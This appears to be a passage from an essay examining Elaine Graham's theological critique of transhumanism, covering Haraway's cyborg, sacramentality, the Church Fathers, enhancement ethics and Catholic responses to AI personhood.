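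The distinction matters much more now than it did in 2002. In 2026 AI systems proved new theorems, some of which settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. If intelligence needs a living body, this should not have happened, unless original mathematics doesn't count as intelligence, which few people would have said beforehand. A defender of the bodily view can correctly point out that these systems learned from text written by people with bodies, but then intelligence depends on bodies only through its history, and a system can have it without a body of its own.

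The results don't prove the assumption Graham described, either. Mathematics is about the most formal thing people do, so success there is little evidence that formal principles also cover a nurse's tact or a carpenter's manual skill. The results also don't affect her objection about values, since someone still chose theorems as a test of intelligence and could have chosen calming a frightened child. The weakness of this objection is that it would apply to any research programme, successful or not, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular machine will work.

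### A church without a god

Graham's later work pays more attention to evidence that transhumanism resembles a religion. Her 2021 article draws on several writers of the late 1990s. David Noble and Margaret Wertheim found in modern technology an old ambition to become gods, ascend to the heavens and abandon the "meat" of the body. Erik Davis argued that occult and apocalyptic dreams had survived the rise of science in hidden form and continued to shape what people wanted from their machines. Graham also cites Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's thesis that transhumanism is a new religious movement, with charismatic leaders, sacred texts, a doctrine of the last things and a promise of *theosis*, or becoming divine.

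Graham's best evidence comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a transhumanist who describes the project in spiritual terms himself. In 2005 he wrote that freeing thought from its biological form could be called "an essentially spiritual quest". He argued that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, all of which people have described God as having without limit. He thought evolution would never become infinite but was heading in that direction.

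Bostrom rejects this way of talking. He traces transhumanism to rational humanism, which relies on science and critical reason instead of revelation, and he wants people to think about the far future without "wishful thinking or mysticism". He mentions the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined an advanced civilisation performing infinitely many computations as the universe collapsed, but says that such ideas never caught on among transhumanists, so Kurzweil can't speak for them all. Graham could answer that transhumanists hold a hidden theology without recognising it. She should be careful with that answer, because if Kurzweil's enthusiasm confirms her theory and Bostrom's denial only shows that the religion is well hidden, nothing a transhumanist said could count against it.

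Whether transhumanism counts as a religion also depends on the definition. The 2015 entry at Critical Posthumanism defines religion broadly, as a symbolic system concerned with ultimate questions about the cosmos and human destiny, partly because some traditions have no god. Transhumanism easily meets this definition, but Marxism probably does too, and the broader the definition, the less a reader learns from hearing that something meets it.

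Even if transhumanism closely resembles religion, that wouldn't show that its goals are bad. Monks ran hospitals for religious reasons, and that doesn't make hospitals bad. As a theologian, Graham can hardly object to a movement for being religious, so her objection must be to the kind of religion it is, one that treats the body as something to escape. Secular transhumanists may not care about bad theology, so to persuade them she would need to show that it leads them to undervalue things that depend on having a body, such as touch or looking after the sick.

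Many enhancement proposals don't involve leaving the body. A drug that improved memory would work in the user's existing brain. Research on ageing is even harder to describe as body-loathing, since most people who want it to succeed want to keep their bodies for longer and in better condition. Bostrom's history includes Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be preserved "with a few friends in a cask of Madeira" and revived by the American sunshine a century later.

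## Her theological alternative and religious responses to AI

Graham, who criticizes transhumanism as bad theology, sketched an alternative in the last chapters of her 2002 book and set it out more clearly in the 2021 article "Cyborg or Goddess?". The title comes from the end of Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto", where Haraway writes that she "would rather be a cyborg than a goddess".

The goddess in that sentence belonged to a feminist spirituality of the 1970s and 1980s, whose followers looked to nature, the female body and an imagined matriarchal past for an image of the divine. Haraway therefore seems to choose technology over religion. Graham finds this ending odd because Haraway attacks either/or choices in the essay, such as human or machine and nature or culture, but ends it with one.

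Graham extends her account of the human to the secular. The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argued that modern people invented "humanity" together with its opposite, a world of mere things and beasts, and at the same time sidelined a "crossed-out God". Graham stresses the part about God. The self-governing individual needed nature and tools to use, and also needed to have nobody above him giving orders. On her account, the people who separated humans from animals and machines were also separating reason from superstition and matter from spirit, so anyone who doubts the first set of divisions has a reason to examine the second.

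Graham takes the term "postsecular" from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who used it to explain religion's return as a political force in the late twentieth century. A postsecular society is one where religion declines, changes and revives at the same time, alongside secular views. Graham doesn't claim that secularisation has reversed. Western churches have lost members and influence, and many people still resist religious arguments in politics, law and education.

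None of this shows that the excluded God exists. Habermas's term describes what people believe, and Latour's history shows only that modern thinkers set God aside, which they may have been right to do, as they were with astrology. The comparison with excluded peoples and animals is also imperfect, because those exclusions had obvious victims, and it is much harder to say who suffers when a physicist leaves God out of an equation. Graham's best answer comes from the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who argues that feminists who equate religion with backwardness fail to recognise religious women as agents. This is a good reason not to despise believers, but it doesn't support their beliefs.

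### A mouse with a crown of thorns

Graham then looks for religion in Haraway's own writing. A sacrament is a material thing or act, such as bread, wine or washing, that Christians regard as both a sign of God's grace and a means of receiving it. Sacramentality extends this idea to the material world in general. Haraway describes herself as anti-Catholic, but a book-length interview with her from 2000 contains the phrase "Catholic sacramentalism". The theologian Jeanine Thweatt-Bates thinks this background explains why Haraway won't separate physical things from their meanings.

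OncoMouse is Graham's main example. Scientists gave this laboratory mouse a cancer-causing gene to study breast cancer, and Harvard patented the mouse in 1988, making it both an animal and an invention. Haraway presents it as a Christ figure with a crown of thorns and alludes to the suffering servant in Isaiah, who bears other people's afflictions. Any redemption in this story comes through a gene and a living body in a laboratory, which is where Graham thinks people should look for the sacred.

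Christians usually insist that Christ accepted his suffering freely, but the mouse had no choice. Calling it Christlike may make people notice its suffering, or it may make them feel better about making it suffer more.

Graham ends by reclaiming the goddess. Ruth Mantin, who writes about goddess religion, argues that goddess and cyborg are both monstrous hybrids that cross boundaries. If the goddess is a power within the earth rather than a ruler above it, the two figures are compatible. Graham can then read Haraway's sentence as rejecting a remote, bodiless God, along with the secular habit of dividing spirit from matter. This reading works only because "goddess" has changed its meaning. Someone who rejects the idea of a lost matriarchal past may well accept Mantin's hybrid, but nothing in Haraway's sentence suggests that she had the hybrid in mind.

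Graham holds that the sacred lies within bodies, tools and nature, and that transcendence need not mean escaping them. She compares this to an ecological form of panentheism, the view that the world exists within a God who is also more than the world. In a passage from her 2002 book that Martínez quotes, she calls sacraments a sign of the "transfiguration" of matter and "not of its effacement or denial". On her view, anything sacred about a hearing implant would lie in the conversation its wearer can now follow, whereas a transhumanist might value the implant as a first step out of the body.

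### Did the theology ever arrive?

Martínez admired the chapter in which Graham first read Haraway this way. It ends by adapting Karl Marx's remark about philosophers to say that the task is not only to interpret the prevailing image of transcendence "but to change it". He expected the final chapter, "Gods and Monsters", to begin changing it, and was frustrated that it only restated the book's main points. He wanted to know how anyone would do this and what it would mean for traditional theology. He was all the more surprised because her 1996 book on gender, *Making the Difference*, had combined theology and theory so well.

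Her later articles partly answer him. "Post/Human Conditions" (2004) closes by proposing transcendence, sacramentality and creativity, both divine and human, as themes for a deeper theological critique, but this still sounds like a plan. In *Being, making and imagining*, Graham (2009) uses Martin Heidegger's grouping of earth, sky, gods and mortals to ask what being human might mean in a technological society. "Bioethics after Posthumanism" (2004) has more substance because it grounds the worth of both people and nature in God. With the 2021 article, she has said where the sacred is and why created things matter.

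That is more theology than Martínez found, but the 2021 article leaves a large gap about death, the subject of transhumanists' most attractive promise. Graham explains what is wrong with wanting to live for ever in a machine, but not what a dying person might hope for instead. She also makes little use of the doctrine that would help her most, the Incarnation, which is the Christian belief that God took on a human body, although she developed the article from one called "Incarnation in a Post/human Age".

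Graham's account of sacramentality also needs a way to distinguish between objects. She writes in the 2002 book that commodities and artefacts are "potentially, redolent with sacred power", but this could apply to a church bell, a phone or a cluster bomb. Her 2021 article hints at a test, which she doesn't develop, when she calls creation "irreducible to human appropriation". Treating something as sacred would then mean refusing to see it only as material for use. This would be a demanding ethic, under which the patent on OncoMouse and much ordinary farming look doubtful.

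### Haraway's irony

Haraway's description of the cyborg as "my ironic faith, my blasphemy" is hardly a statement of religious belief, so the religious reading may be Graham's own. Graham partly admitted this in her 2002 book, where she called her interpretation "heretical" because it brought out religious allusions that Haraway had left implicit.

Graham's best defence is that irony and seriousness can go together. Haraway remarks at the start of the manifesto that blasphemy seems to require taking things very seriously, and the mouse's crown of thorns is too elaborate to be a passing joke. This is good evidence that Haraway thinks in Catholic patterns, but not that she thinks anything is sacred, since people can keep a religious habit of mind after they stop believing. Graham's theology needs its own reasons, because neither Haraway's imagery nor her unbelief is evidence for or against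 it.

### Passionless saints

Graham blames the longing to escape the body on the image of a God who never changes or feels. A more serious difficulty for her argument is that many early Christians worshipped a God very like that. Edwards (2025), in *The Fathers, Computers and Us*, suggests that the Church Fathers, the leading Christian writers of the first centuries, may have valued embodiment, memory and emotion less than modern opponents of AI do. Clement of Alexandria treated the pursuit of pleasure as a disorder of the soul. The monk Evagrius told beginners to cultivate *apatheia*, or freedom from passion, and to quench their desires with hunger and fatigue. Gregory of Nyssa believed that God gave people sexual organs only because he foresaw the fall.

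Edwards doesn't mention Graham, but he also gives reasons to doubt her link between a passionless God and a wish for power. Evagrius called love the offspring of *apatheia*. A monk who no longer minded hunger or insults could devote himself entirely to other people. The Fathers had a similar reason for thinking God couldn't be hurt or changed, since a God whom outside forces could affect might fail to keep his promises.

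Edwards also offers the best reply on Graham's behalf. He says the early church had "a far more cordial and literal faith" in the body's future immortality than its modern critics have. The martyrs gave up their bodies willingly because they expected to get them back without the blemishes. He compares this belief with the physicist Tipler's prediction that everyone who has ever lived will return as digital information, and concludes that this kind of immortality would not have satisfied the Fathers because it involved no creation out of nothing, no fall and no redemption through Christ.

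Like Graham, the Fathers wanted to keep the body. But most of them expected a body that wouldn't decay, go hungry or have children, which is closer to what many transhumanists want than to the vulnerable life Graham defends. Her theology is easier to defend as a reform of Christian tradition than as a return to it. Her 2002 book fits the idea of reform, since it calls for changing the image of transcendence. Her 2021 article fits it less well, because she refers there to the "heretical, patriarchal god" (perhaps a slip for "hierarchical"). If she means the dispassionate God, Edwards's evidence suggests that this God was orthodox.

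### A purpose for changeable creatures

Burdett and Lorrimar (2019), in *Creatures Bound For Glory*, apply Graham's theology to the debate over human enhancement. They argue that every position in the debate depends on an idea of the good life, and they compare the positions using two Christian ideas. *Creaturehood* means that people are limited, dependent on God and one another, and good as they are. *Deification* means that God's grace will transform people to share in the divine life.

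Transhumanists lean towards deification, though without God. Bostrom, for instance, wants people to live longer and have better minds and emotions than they do now. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, leans towards creaturehood, also without relying on God. He argues that seriousness, a taste for beauty and the possibility of virtue depend on having a limited body.

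Burdett and Lorrimar draw on Graham when they move from describing these positions to offering their own. In "Bioethics after Posthumanism", Graham argued that secular accounts of human nature are flawed because they separate humanity and nature from God, and she called for restoring "a theological horizon". Human worth would then not depend on how useful people are or how far anyone can perfect them. Burdett and Lorrimar extend this criticism to secular ideas of the good life, including those of the critical posthumanists. They like the critical posthumanists' emphasis on how creatures depend on one another, but they think this school celebrates human changeability without saying what the change is for.

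This turns Graham's argument against the school she sympathises with most, and it may also count against some of her own later work. The God of her 2004 article confers value from beyond the world and could plausibly give human life a purpose. It is less clear that the goddess of her 2021 work, who makes the earth sacred, could do the same.

Burdett and Lorrimar propose that people are creatures whom God will bring to glory. In their view, technology may improve the future that grows out of the present, but only God can bring about the final transformation. They conclude that enhancements are "neither categorically prohibited nor imperative" and require continuing ethical deliberation. A family considering a memory drug would learn from this that the drug won't bring salvation, but they would still have to decide whether to try it.

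### Graham on AI

In her 2002 book, Graham questions the assumption that intelligence is purely formal. She also discusses Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of stories about robots with built-in safety rules. She suggests reading the stories as a series of incidents in the "growing discontinuity between robotic motivation and human comprehension", a phrase that Martínez quotes. AI researchers now have much the same worry about real systems, whose reasons for acting can be hard to discover.

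Graham (2023) reviewed Michael Paulus's *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (2023) for the journal *Theology*. Paulus observes that people often draw on Christian stories about the end of the world when they imagine AI. He thinks knowing those stories better could change how people use AI and help them see how artificial agents might improve the world.

Other Christian writers have asked whether a machine could ever count as a person. Edwards argues that a lack of feeling isn't enough to show that machines can't love, which is why many people would deny that they could be persons. For the Church Fathers, he points out, even God's love was not an emotion. He doesn't conclude that machines do love, and remarks that nobody is moved by the generosity of a website whose algorithm has worked out their interests. He ends by saying that only the future can determine what it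 is to be human, or a person, a view Graham would probably prefer to a definition.

### Tools and persons

Pope Leo XIV has been much more definite. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), devotes 245 paragraphs to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* treats the encyclical's short passage on transhumanism and posthumanism as one of its central parts. According to this commentary, Leo argues from dignity, justice and fraternity, which are not specifically Christian terms, because people who have lost their sense of humanity's grandeur could hardly make sense of God becoming human.

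Christian transhumanists have replied too. *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026) takes up the encyclical's question of what new technologies will do "to uplift the least among us", which is very close to Graham's complaint about uploading and clean water.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo addressed a meeting of AI scientists and Vatican officials, organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he told them "machines are tools, not persons". He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". He also said that the future of AI is not predetermined and that some decisions must never be delegated to machines.

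"Tools, not persons" is a very clear case of ontological hygiene. Graham refuses to fix a human essence, so she can't rule out machine persons merely by saying they lack it. She would also object to contrasting tools with persons, since she thinks tools partly make people what they are. She would probably ask whose idea of the natural lies behind the Register's praise for a "natural humanism."

But Pope Leo's argument against legal personhood doesn't require a fixed human essence. Companies are legal persons without being considered human. Lawmakers created that category and can decide how far to extend it by looking at who would benefit. If an AI system could be legally to blame for a wrongful arrest, the company that sold it and the police who relied on it might avoid responsibility. Graham has long asked who is making the choices when people talk about what technology does, so she has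 good reason to share the pope's worry.

Graham and Catholic teaching may also be closer on human worth than her suspicion of essences suggests. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made and loves them, whatever their abilities. Graham also thinks God confers value, so on either view a cleverer machine cannot reduce a person's worth. But she extends this value to nature and thinks manufactured things can carry the sacred, so she has no obvious reason to say that a machine could never matter for its own sake.

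Leo and Graham would be most likely to disagree about a machine that could suffer. Under Leo's rule, it would still be a tool, while Graham would want to know what justified the rule. Leo's concern about responsibility would still be reasonable, because protecting something doesn't require making it a legal person. British law, for example, limits what scientists may do to laboratory mice and holds the scientists responsible.
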